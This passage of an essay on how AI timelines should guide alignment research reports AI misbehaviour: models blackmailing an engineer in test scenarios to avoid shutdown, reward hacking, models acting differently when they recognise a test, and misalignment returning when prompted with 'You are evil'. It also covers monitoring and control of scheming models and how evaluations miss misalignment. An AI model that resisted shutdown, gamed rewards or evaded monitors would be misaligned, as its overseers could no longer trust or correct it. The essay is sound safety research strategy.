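Levin thinks that research aimed at long timelines does worse than the degree under this reasoning. A policy graduate becomes useful in 2029 and can adapt to whatever is happening then. The researcher has to guess now what AI development will look like much later, when more people will be working on the problem. The need to guess is a stronger objection to a method for monitoring some future kind of AI than to a theory of goals, which might apply to many kinds of system. But a theory that avoids assumptions about future AI may be too general to use.

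### How much the future is worth

Levin's multipliers are for work that reduces risk. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill argue that people who compare timelines should also ask how good the future would be if they succeeded. They distinguish two kinds of impact. Takeover impact comes from reducing the chance that AI systems seize control from people. Trajectory impact comes from improving the future if they do not, for example by making it harder for someone to stage a coup with AI. If *P* is the chance of avoiding takeover and *K* is the value of the future if people avoid it, a piece of work gains

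*(P after − P before) × K before + P after × (K after − K before)*

where "before" and "after" mean without the work and with it. The first term is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact. *K* is 0 for a future as bad as one following AI takeover, and 1 for the best future that people could achieve.

Taylor and MacAskill estimated *K* for three possible dates for the full automation of AI R&D: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They assumed that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from the chance of getting close to the best possible future, and that four kinds of failure could prevent this. Fewer than 20 people could end up controlling almost everything. A catastrophe such as a war or an engineered pandemic could kill everyone or do lasting damage to civilisation. Too few of the people with power might have good enough values to begin with. People could also fail to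 reflect on their values properly, or to strike bargains with others who want different things. The table gives each author's estimated chance of avoiding each failure, assuming that people avoid AI takeover and all the failures in the rows above.

| Failure avoided | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
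| Other catastrophes | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Too few people with good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Failures of reflection or bargaining | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future (*K*) | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

*K* is the product of the four probabilities above it. Avoiding takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's estimates, and 54% more on MacAskill's. They expect takeoff to be faster if AI comes early, which would give institutions less warning and make a coup easier. But they also think China is more likely to lead if AI comes late, and that a Chinese lead would make extreme concentration of power more likely. Taylor, for example, gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country on the shortest timeline and 50% on the longest.

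(There seems to be a slip in Taylor's figure for 2045. The four probabilities multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would make the future worth about 75% more on 2035 timelines than on 2045 timelines, instead of the 93% that the authors report.)

A researcher who wants to prevent takeover should therefore focus on the scenario in which AI arrives in 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by 29–54% more in that case than if AI arrived in 2035, assuming the two dates are equally likely. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that people who already know the field well and can start immediately would meet this condition. Their work would be especially scarce if AI came soon, because there would be little time to train anyone else.

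Taylor and MacAskill think that funders trying to prevent takeover should, by contrast, concentrate on timelines nearer 2035. People trying to improve the future in other ways should look further ahead still, perhaps to 2045. A funder would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before 2028, since there would be too few projects and people to pay for. With more time, organisations can grow to absorb the money. A later takeoff is also likely to be slower, and funders might then have years in which to pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers.

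Growth explains part of the difference between a funder and a researcher. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that the effective altruism community, which includes many people working on AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year. They count such growth as a reason to favour longer timelines, because money, researchers and knowledge accumulate. But if the total safety work ever done grew at those rates, it would be 4 to 28 times as large by 2046 as by 2031. An experienced researcher whose output stays the same would become a much smaller part of the effort, unlike a funder whose investments grow with the field or a student who is about to become far more productive.

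The advice to direct workers also needs adjusting for the date. When Taylor and MacAskill published the note in January 2026, the end of 2027 was almost two years away. A one-year study that starts in January 2027 would finish at that deadline, leaving companies no time to adopt the results. It would do nothing to reduce the risk in the 2027 scenario, so it could not reduce it by 50% more there than in the 2035 scenario. The case for a short-timelines project has to be based on dates the project can meet, which for this study means 2028 at the earliest.

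Accounting for the value of the future also weakens Levin's result. If his multiplier of 3 covers only the reduction in risk, and the importance figures do not already reflect what is at stake, dividing it by 1.29 or 1.54 leaves between 1.9 and 2.3, which still counts against the master's degree. The milder multiplier of 1.5 falls to between 1.0 and 1.2, which again puts the degree slightly ahead.

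Taylor and MacAskill have little confidence in the numbers. They initially expected the future to be more valuable on longer timelines, because short ones seemed so chaotic. The exercise made them less sure of this, mostly because of China. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 look best. Most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the rows on values and on reflection and bargaining. Taylor calls her figures for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection. They consider the idea of including the value of the future more important than their estimate of it, which seems right, since the idea holds even if every number in the table is wrong.

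### Disagreements about facts and goals

People disagree about leverage partly because they have different goals. MacAskill's estimates of the future's value are about a fifth of Taylor's for 2027, largely because he gives much lower odds that enough people with power will have good enough values. He puts some weight on the view that only people with some sympathy for utilitarianism would qualify. Someone with a lower standard might care only about avoiding takeover, near-total dictatorship and other catastrophes. They would need only the first two rows of the table, where the advantage of 2035 over 2027 shrinks to 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's, so they could largely ignore this objection to working on short timelines.

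How much someone values an excellent future over an acceptable one also affects whether they work on takeover at all. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 80%, then on Taylor's estimate for 2027, eliminating the remaining risk would gain 0.2 × 0.21, or 0.04. Making the future as good as possible whenever people avoid takeover would gain 0.8 × 0.79, or 0.63. Nobody can do either completely, and the larger figure does not measure how easy it is to make progress. But it explains why people who accept this scale might spend their careers on trajectory impact. For that kind of work, Taylor and MacAskill favour longer timelines because people are more likely to avoid takeover in them, so the improvement is more likely to matter. They do not know whether the improvement would also be easier to make.

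Greenblatt said he sympathised most with this counterargument. He would be more inclined to favour long timelines if people should put a large share of their effort into improving the future in ways other than preventing takeover, and if that work had more leverage on longer timelines. He was very uncertain about both claims but did not accept either. How much effort should go to such work depends partly on a person's goals, but its leverage is mostly a factual question.

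When two people both want to prevent takeover, their important disagreements are factual. They may expect different numbers of researchers to work on safety by 2035, or different rates of diminishing returns. They might also disagree about whether early arrival is more dangerous because takeoff would be faster, or safer because current models learn from human writing and so gain a deep understanding of human values. Taylor and MacAskill take the second possibility seriously, even though they think longer timelines are probably safer overall. Disagreements about China involve both facts and goals. Whether China will lead AI development is a factual question, but how much worse that would make the future depends partly on what someone values.

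The value of working on early arrival also depends on how many researchers are already doing it. If many have already moved to short timelines, the next one adds less, and a multiplier based on neglectedness should be smaller. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would avoid this work because they would look silly if AI did not arrive early. A person might correctly give early arrival a 1% chance, but after 20 uneventful years everyone would think the chance had been zero. Ord now suspects that people working on AI risk may have gone too far the other way, while Levin is not sure that the field's efforts are far from what his weighted figures imply.

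## Research that AI companies can use within a few years

A researcher who prepares for AGI to arrive early still has to pick a project. Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he asked what he would tell an AI company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months.

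### Plans written for short timelines

Hobbhahn set two minimum goals. The company must stop anyone from stealing its models' weights (the numbers that training produces). The first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not succeed at scheming (secretly working against the people who oversee it). He hoped such an AI would do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, so his plan only has to reach that point. He assumed that nobody would make a major breakthrough in alignment before then, and that AGI would be a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

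His top priorities were things a company could start on immediately. Current models work through problems in written text, called a chain of thought, and he wanted companies to keep it readable even if that doubled the cost of ordinary uses. They would monitor both the reasoning and the model's actions. They would also need safeguards, called control, to limit the damage a scheming model could do if the text stopped being readable or honest. Researchers would study when and why models scheme, and build evaluations to check whether the other measures worked.

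Hobbhahn gave lower priority to fundamental research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight (supervising AI at tasks people struggle to check). He wanted this research to continue, but thought that figuring out the fundamentals first was too risky if AGI was two or three years away. Under this plan, the monitoring study from the earlier example would rank near the top and the theory of goals much lower.

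Some of the urgent work is slow, however. Hobbhahn doubted that companies could meet the strictest security recommendations within two or three years, and some measures they would need when AI automates their research may take years to develop. One reader pointed out that the plan assumes governments will not react in time. A plan that relied on governments would include more work on demonstrating dangerous capabilities and explaining misalignment to senior officials.

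The "Bumpers" approach, which Anthropic described on its alignment blog, is another plan for short timelines. Developers test a model for misalignment, and if they find it, they undo as much of the recent training as necessary and try again with what they have learned. They repeat this until the model appears aligned, or until they have failed often enough to change plans. They keep monitoring the model after release. The approach depends on evaluations that catch misalignment, so a better evaluation improves every round.

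In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released "Plan A", which describes the best course of action it could come up with. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the plan starts from a timeline similar to that of *AI 2027* but is a wish list, not a prediction. The plan is closer to policy than to a list of experiments, so it is less useful to an alignment researcher choosing a project.

### From a paper to a trained model

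Inoculation prompting shows how quickly a company can adopt a result. *Inoculation Prompting*, published by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues on 16 October 2025, addresses a common problem with training data. If some of the example programs cheat by passing the tests without solving the task, a model trained on them learns to cheat too. The researchers added an instruction to cheat to every training prompt. A model that already cheats when asked to does not have to change much to match the examples, so it is less likely to pick up cheating as a habit. When the researchers later left the instruction out, the model mostly wrote honest solutions.

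Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), which cites Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic published the system card for Opus 4.6, a document describing the model and its safety tests, in February 2026, about four months after inoculation prompting was published. The training must have happened earlier still.

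The time to payoff includes the research before publication. If that took six months, which is only a guess, the total would be ten months. The paper also had an unusually short route into the company, because its two lead authors were on Anthropic's fellowship programme and two co-authors worked at Anthropic. An outsider should expect a longer delay and multiply a project's value by the chance that any company adopts it.

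Finding out how well inoculation prompting works is taking longer than putting it to use. The original experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Africa and Holmes cite later work on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. In that work, inoculation prompting gave only partial protection against reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating).

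The bad behaviour can also come back. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that models trained this way behaved well by default but often became misaligned again when told "You are evil". Africa and Holmes tried to fix this by replacing the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type, then removing that token before deployment. They tested this on a Qwen model that had learned to give reckless advice about extreme sports. Typing the English instruction made 32% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned after an existing version of inoculation, compared with 0.1% after theirs. But their method failed on flattery and harassment, and on two of the three models an attacker with access to the weights could restore some of the bad behaviour. Thirteen months after the first paper, researchers were still working out where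 the technique was reliable.

### Training, evaluations and probes

Evaluations sometimes lead directly to changes in training. Anthropic published its first detailed alignment assessment in the *System Card* (2025) for its Claude 4 models, which were released in May 2025. In tests later that year, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

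*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop this. Anthropic first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios, which reduced the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on 28 times more data from scenarios resembling the test. It also improved the model's behaviour more broadly.

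Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Once a company trains a model on something close to a test, a good score is weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. A researcher who designs evaluations may therefore get more lasting value from a method for generating new tests than from one fixed set.

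Tests can also miss severe misalignment. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

Interpretability has reached deployed models mainly through probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra computation. In January 2025, Hobbhahn called monitoring neglected and thought nobody had tried very hard to make such tools work in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had put probes into the public version of its Gemini model.

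They first had to make probes trained on short prompts work on long ones, where averaging over thousands of harmless words can hide a few harmful ones. Training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much, so they changed how the probe combines its readings. Their selected design averages the readings over short stretches of text and takes the highest average. It builds on a design that McKenzie and colleagues (2025) had published seven months earlier in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. When a language model handled the 8% of cases where the probe was unsure, the two together made fewer errors than either alone, although the uncertainty in this comparison was large.

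These probes are designed to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. They do not detect a model that is deceiving its developers, and they do little to stop attackers who keep adjusting their prompts. A study of deceptive outputs could reuse much of the engineering, but it would need training examples of deception, and realistic ones are hard to get.

### Whether dangerous systems will resemble current ones

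Most of this work assumes that the first dangerous AI systems will be similar to current ones, an assumption Hobbhahn made explicitly. In August 2022, commenters on John Wentworth's post *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* discussed how far this assumption depends on timelines. The post argues that timelines rarely affect what alignment researchers should do unless AI is very close.

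Daniel Paleka replied that the first dangerous models are much more likely to look like current ones if AI is less than ten years away than if it is ten to thirty years away. Interpretability methods for transformers might fail completely on networks with a different basic design. He thought only the work on superposition in Anthropic's 2022 interpretability papers had a chance of carrying over. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

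Wentworth agreed that the architecture mattered but said this was a separate question. He thought most people forecasting timelines would do more useful work by asking directly which architecture would get there first.

Adam Jermyn, later a co-author of *Teaching Claude Why*, answered that timelines help to predict the architecture. If AI comes soon, it will probably use something like current methods, whereas a longer wait gives people time to invent others. Wentworth agreed that the two are correlated but thought the architecture determines the date. He was willing to accept a narrower argument, that the time current methods need to reach AGI affects whether something else overtakes them. Jermyn then gave an example in which the date affects the architecture. If humanity lost the ability to make chips, his timelines would lengthen whatever architecture he had expected, and researchers would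 have time to discover more efficient designs that nobody can build today.

A deliberate slowdown is a more realistic version of Jermyn's example. It would delay AI without showing that current methods were inadequate, and companies might use the time to replace them. But Wentworth was right that a researcher with direct evidence about architecture should use it. In the earlier example, someone who became confident that companies would still be using transformers in 2046 might raise their estimate of the monitoring study's value from 4 to 7 if AI arrived in 2036, and from 1 to 4 if it arrived in 2046. With probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40% for 2029, 2036 and 2046, the study's expected value would rise from 4.6 to 6.7 without any change in their timelines.

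Others doubt that current methods will lead to AGI at all. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* describes a "conceptual AGI" view, in which the first AGI will combine a set of significant ideas about intelligence, many of which depend on earlier ones. The author believes, though not very strongly, that some of these ideas are still missing. If so, a tool built for today's models might not work on AGI, even if AGI comes fairly soon.

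Research may not transfer to future models even if they keep the same architecture. Anthropic trained Claude 4 to behave harmlessly almost entirely on ordinary conversations. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but not for agents that used tools and acted by themselves. The researcher therefore also has to ask how companies will train and use future models.

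### The case for waiting

Toby Ord made a more general argument against early research in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He compared thinking about the distant future to being nearsighted, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer might discover that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

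Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. It does not take much pessimism to reach that figure. Suppose a project has a 75% chance of addressing the right risk and a 50% chance of taking the right approach to it, and a 50% chance that nobody else would have done it. If better tools would also make the work twice as productive later, doing it now is worth 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 9%, of doing it at the best time. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

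His guess depended on how far away human-level AI was. The surveys he cited put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. A researcher in 2027 who is preparing for AI in 2029 can study models that are probably only a few generations older than the dangerous ones, so most of the discount no longer applies. If AI arrives in 2046, the same study could still need something like the original discount.

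People with long timelines should not necessarily do foundational research instead. Ord's advice was to spend the early years attracting people, improving skills and working out which problems matter, and to leave most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for research that has to happen in a long sequence of steps, although he was unsure how early it needed to start. He also thought some early research would be worthwhile for what it revealed about the problem. The blackmail tests, for example, exposed a gap in Anthropic's training while there was still time to fix it.

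### What carried over from before 2022

The years before ChatGPT are a partial test of this argument, because researchers were then working on image classifiers and game-playing agents and did not know that large language models would become the main concern.

Learning from human preferences carried over best to language models. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to choose between pairs of short video clips and used their choices to train agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. About five years later, OpenAI used the same idea to train language models to follow instructions, and it became a standard part of building chatbots. Hobbhahn wrote in 2025 that it worked better than he would have expected around 2020. Its limits appeared when companies started building agents, as Kutasov and colleagues found with Claude 4.

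Interpretability research on image models was only partly useful for language models. Kramár and colleagues credit the linear probe, the simplest kind of probe, to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who tried it on image classifiers. The method needs only activations and labels, so it works just as well on language models. Chris Olah and colleagues later traced how particular neurons in an image classifier combined to detect curves or the heads of dogs. Those findings were of little direct use for language models, which have no curve detectors. But Olah and colleagues also noticed that one neuron could respond to several unrelated things, which led towards the superposition hypothesis, the part of Anthropic's 2022 work that Paleka expected to last.

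Safety tests in toy environments carried over least. In 2017 DeepMind released a set of small grid worlds in which an agent could, for example, avoid being switched off or behave differently when its supervisor was absent. Language-model developers cannot learn much from how those agents scored, but the questions behind the tests are still relevant. Companies now ask whether a model sabotages its work or behaves differently when it recognises a test. It is hard to know whether the grid worlds helped anyone think of these questions or whether the questions would have been obvious once the models existed.

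The table compares how long the successful methods took to reach a company's models.

| Method | Published | Use in a company's models | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 2016 | Basis for Gemini's probes, by January 2026 | 9–10 years |
| Learning from human preferences | 2017 | OpenAI's instruction-following models, early 2022 | About 5 years |
| Probe design by McKenzie and colleagues | June 2025 | Informed Google DeepMind's work on Gemini, by January 2026 | About 7 months |
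| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, by February 2026 | About 4 months |

The two fast results came from people who were already studying language models, and the newer probe design reached Gemini quickly partly because the basic method was already nine years old. These cases were chosen because they worked, so they can't be used to estimate how often projects succeed. They suggest that general methods stay useful longer than findings about particular systems. The monitoring study's conclusion about a 2027 model will soon be out of date, but its procedure for testing a monitor could remain useful for several generations of models, and perhaps after a change of architecture.

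### Whether companies would do the work anyway

If a piece of research is useful to AI companies right away, they have a reason to do it themselves. An outside researcher then only makes it happen sooner, which matters only if AI arrives in the meantime. With the constant yearly chance of arrival used earlier, if a company would have produced the same result *d* years later and the median arrival date is *m* years away, the share of the project's value that the researcher can claim is

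*share = 1 − 2^(−d/m)*

| The company would have done it | Median of 3 years | Median of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months later | 11% | 2% |
| 2 years later | 37% | 7% |
| Never | 100% | 100% |

Short timelines make a head start more valuable, but work that a company would soon do anyway should still be discounted heavily. Suppose the median timeline is three years, a company would have finished a one-year project six months after the researcher, and nobody else would do the five-year project. To be an equally good choice, the five-year project would then need to be only about a quarter as valuable as the one-year project, rather than 2.5 times as valuable.

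The formula exaggerates the loss, because a company that uses someone else's result can assign its own staff to another problem. If their work on that problem is equally useful, it makes up for most of the loss. A published method can also help several companies, including those that would never have developed it.

The delay would have been longer for some projects than for others. If any one of the papers on inoculation prompting had not existed, companies would probably have learned about the idea within months. Wichers and colleagues list two other groups that were working on closely related methods at the same time, and Tan and colleagues came up with the name. Probes that stop users from planning cyberattacks also protect companies from public embarrassment and legal trouble, so companies have good reason to build them.

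Companies seem slower to look for misalignment in their own systems. In a January 2025 post, Hobbhahn called for every AI company to have a full team building monitors, with priority for agents used inside the company. Nineteen months later, in August 2026, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* after its security incidents. It reports that the company had expanded monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. A researcher who had demonstrated the gap in monitoring earlier might have sped this up, although the company might also have ignored them until something went wrong.

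A researcher can therefore benefit from asking a company's staff which work they expect to postpone. If the staff already plan to run a monitoring study next quarter, the researcher should probably choose something else. Independent checks of a company's safety claims are an exception, because outsiders have reason to want someone else to repeat a test even if the company has already run it.

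## Foundational research that takes many years

AI companies have little reason to pay for a theory that might take decades to become useful. A researcher who works on one is therefore unlikely to duplicate work that a company would soon do anyway, but is much more likely to run out of time. Hiring more people speeds up only some kinds of research.

### Research steps that have to come in order

Serial depth is the number of research steps that researchers have to take one after another, however many people are working. Ord's 2014 essay on timing compares this to building a skyscraper, where each storey rests on the one below. The theory of goals might be similar. Researchers may need a good definition of a goal before they can prove anything about how training produces goals, and they may need those proofs before they can design a test for real models. Thirty people could try thirty definitions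 at once, which would make it more likely that one works, but they would still have to take the three steps in order.

Ord thought it could be worth starting early on a risk that needs a lot of new and deep research, because each extra person working in parallel near the end contributes less. He was least certain about this factor, though. Examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and he did not know how to weigh that against the chance of working on the wrong problem.

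Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on AI risk, thought the head start might have to be much longer. In *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022), he imagined that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of them can be divided into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years and can't be sped up, so a tenth of the work determines the finishing date. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes the other 900 person-years, because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year pieces.

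Soares expected time to be the scarce resource, though he said the real situation was more complicated. Many people can observe the behaviour of current models at once, but finding the right concepts is slower. His examples were Einstein's general relativity, which took about eight years (1907 to 1915), and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. Sometimes a field has to train a new generation on a flawed framework before anyone can see past it, and he thought 25 years would be fast for that.

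The difference between Ord's two years of serial work and Soares's 25 can matter more than a researcher's timelines. The table shows how likely each amount of work is to be finished before AI arrives, assuming, as before, that AI has the same chance of arriving each year.

| Median time until AI arrives | 2 years of serial work | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 63% | 10% | 0.3% |
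| 5 years | 76% | 25% | 3% |
| 10 years | 87% | 50% | 18% |
| 20 years | 93% | 71% | 42% |

The last column is too pessimistic for forecasts with long tails, such as the Kokotajlo forecast, which put at least a 10% probability on dates after 2050.

Several people who commented on Soares's post doubted that alignment is so serial. One pointed out that his examples all came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering goes much faster with more resources, as in wartime. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what solving it would involve. A third suggested that a non-rigorous "craft" of alignment might be good enough for the next generation of AI, which could then help to align the one after. This would work only if takeoff were slow enough for the craft to keep up with each new generation, and if people could tell whether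 the AI's help was good.

The number of research steps that must happen in sequence can also change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to divide up and coordinate work as a separate input to research, one that better tools can increase. Engineers improving a robot factory have to try one round of changes before they can plan the next, unless they have a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once. Theorists have few such simulators. A mathematician can check a proof, but it may take years of trying to use a definition to find out whether it was the right one.

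### Direction, skills and growth

Ord gave three other reasons to start early. The most general is course setting, which means finding out whether people are heading in the wrong direction. If a field is training specialists for a risk that turns out to be minor, it wastes less if it discovers this in 2027 than in 2035.

People who acquire a lasting skill early also have longer to use it. Ord included political influence and better-run organisations in this category, as long as they need little upkeep.

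Growing the movement could have the largest effect. Ord thought an hour spent on this early might produce a hundred extra hours of work later, but he warned that a movement that grows too quickly can lose its values or collapse. Research can help a movement grow by giving its subject enough academic credibility to attract mainstream researchers. Ord also thought a movement would struggle to survive if its ideas stayed too abstract for too long.

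Building skills and growing the field are weaker reasons to do foundational research when timelines are short. A field that grows by 20% a year is 6.2 times as large after ten years but only 1.7 times as large after three. Influencing the field's direction loses less of its value, since showing that a popular safety method does not work can change what people do within months.

Foundational research is still a small enough field for one person to affect its growth. The organisers of Agent Foundations 2026, a conference on the mathematics of agents, planned for about 35 people, according to an announcement on Matt Dellago's LessWrong page. A theorist who trains two good students adds noticeably to a field this small, though the students may need several years before they can contribute.

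### Three programmes and what they still need

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mainly on theory, wants to predict failures too rare to show up in tests. In *Low probability estimation* (2025), ARC's Jacob Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, testers who try a million inputs will almost certainly miss the failure.

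ARC's alternative is to calculate the probability of failure from the model's weights. Starting with the distribution of the inputs, its method calculates the averages, variances and more complicated statistics of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows in theory and in experiments that the method is more efficient than random sampling on one simple type of network, a wide multilayer perceptron.

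Those networks had random weights, and trained networks are much harder because training adds structure that the calculation has to take into account. Michael Winer of ARC writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC wants to record new structure as training adds it, since a finished network could in principle hide its algorithm from anyone who inspects only the weights. But he says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate. ARC also has to handle real data and choose a mathematical definition of the behaviour it wants.

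Some of this research needs more people and some needs more time. Winer calls the work on estimators "extremely parallelizable", because ARC can ask academics in different fields to extend it to the kinds of computation they know best. Work on real data still requires too much background knowledge to give to them. He thinks the most neglected part is choosing what to align an AI to. This requires a good understanding of how the rest of ARC's methods would work, and he does not expect to be able to test ideas about it for years.

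Paul Christiano came back to run ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he gives a roughly 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6–12 months.

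Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts further from current AI. She wants a mathematical theory of agents, which she defines as systems that learn about the world and make long-term plans to achieve goals. The theory should cover humans, current AI systems and possible future ones. With it, researchers could state exactly what it means for an AI to be aligned and prove that an alignment method works under given assumptions.

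In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy builds on the existing mathematics of machine learning, which leaves out much of what an agent has to deal with. She lists three priorities. One is to handle cases where the truth is not among the hypotheses a learner considers. Standard results usually assume it is, but this assumption fails when the world contains other agents as complicated as the learner. Another is to explain how agents can reason about their own thinking and avoid irreversible mistakes. The third is to explain how learners exploit the way the world is built from simpler parts, which might show why deep learning works. Without that explanation, her theorems may not apply to the networks companies train.

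Kosoy's team, which consists of her and Alex Appel, spent about $400,000 in a year. An appeal for money to hire a third researcher raised nothing. The team is still producing results, and Kosoy announced two new papers in 2025.

In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, by Will Petillo, Kosoy said she expected dangerous AI to be multiple decades away, though the interview took place well before the forecasts of 2026. Her case for theory does not depend entirely on that estimate. She argued that even if governments delay AI, the delay only gives people more time, which they need to use to develop a theory.

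John Wentworth's programme is about abstraction, which *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) illustrates with a gas. Molecules in a box collide chaotically, so a small uncertainty about their motion soon ruins any detailed prediction. Only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful for predicting what the gas will do. An alien or a superintelligence would have to summarise the gas in the same way. If many other concepts are natural in this sense, researchers might be able to find them inside an AI, choose one that describes what people want, and redirect the AI's planning towards it.

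Wentworth and his collaborator spent most of 2023 and 2024 on "natural latents". A natural latent is information that can be learned from any one of many separate parts of a system and that explains what those parts have in common. Temperature is an example for the different regions of a gas. The theory helps identify which variables belong in a high-level description, but does little to identify the laws that connect them. Researchers also need to know how neural networks represent such concepts, a question Wentworth considers wide open. He is now looking for the next major result and does not know what it will look like.

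Several readers of the update were unimpressed. One thought the theory tried to explain too much from too few examples, and that some human values might depend too heavily on how human minds work for an AI to share the concepts behind them. Another compared looking for a general theory of concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy. If that comparison is right, understanding concepts will take thousands of separate contributions. Researchers could do more of the work in parallel than Wentworth's plan suggests, but there would be far more work in total.

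In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth (2024) guessed that AI able to improve itself was about ten years away, or more like two or three if the new reasoning models turned out to be as important as people claimed. In the slower case, he also expected a slump in AI within a year or so. No slump came, which by his reasoning makes the faster case more likely. A year later he still planned to work on foundations "until very late in the game". On short timelines he expects to hand some work to AI, but thinks people will still need enough understanding to tell real progress from plausible nonsense.

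### Whether long timelines are likely enough

The simplest argument for these programmes is that advanced AI may arrive late enough for them to finish. In 2023, *Views on when AGI comes* argued that people should work on projects that would help if AGI comes in 20 or 50 years, as well as on projects for the next ten years. The argument requires only that long timelines have a reasonable probability.

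Evidence from 2026 has lowered that probability, but most forecasters still put it above zero. In August, Halstead gave a 20% chance that even the Automated Coder would arrive after January 2035 if nobody slowed progress. On such a forecast, a theory that needs eight years still has a real chance of being finished in time. One that needs 25 years has perhaps a 10% chance on the Kokotajlo forecast, so its results would have to be about ten times as valuable as those of a project that is sure to finish for it to be an equally good choice.

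The field should probably have someone preparing for AI that arrives in 2046, but it does not follow that any particular researcher should. As Cotton-Barratt pointed out, a later date gives many other people time to help. A researcher therefore has the strongest case for starting a theory in 2027 if they can identify a step that other work has to wait for. Otherwise, someone who starts in 2032 with better tools might achieve as much.

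### Results along the way

Wentworth argues that good foundational work should produce useful results along the way, not only after decades. When a commenter on his 2022 post gave defining agency as an example of work that becomes useful only after a long period of work, he replied that the most important progress comes from solving problems shared by many approaches, because each solution makes several new strategies possible. For example, he began studying abstraction to understand agents, but thought it might also help people build interpretability tools.

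If he is right, the calculation changes a great deal. Suppose a programme needs 25 years but delivers 30% of its value after five. With a median of ten years until AI arrives, counting the early results raises the programme's expected value from 18% to 34% of its full value. With a median of three years, it rises from 0.3% to about 10%, nearly all of it from the early results. A researcher with short timelines should therefore judge the programme almost entirely by what it will produce in its first few years.

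There is some evidence that theory can produce such results. Timaeus, a research group, bases its work on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn that Wentworth also expects to need. In its review of 2024, the group reported that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters. It planned to concentrate in 2025 on techniques that could make current and near-future models safer. ARC's work on random networks might also make some kinds of training more efficient, particularly when rare events account for most of the error. (A faster training method could help people build dangerous AI as well as safe AI.)

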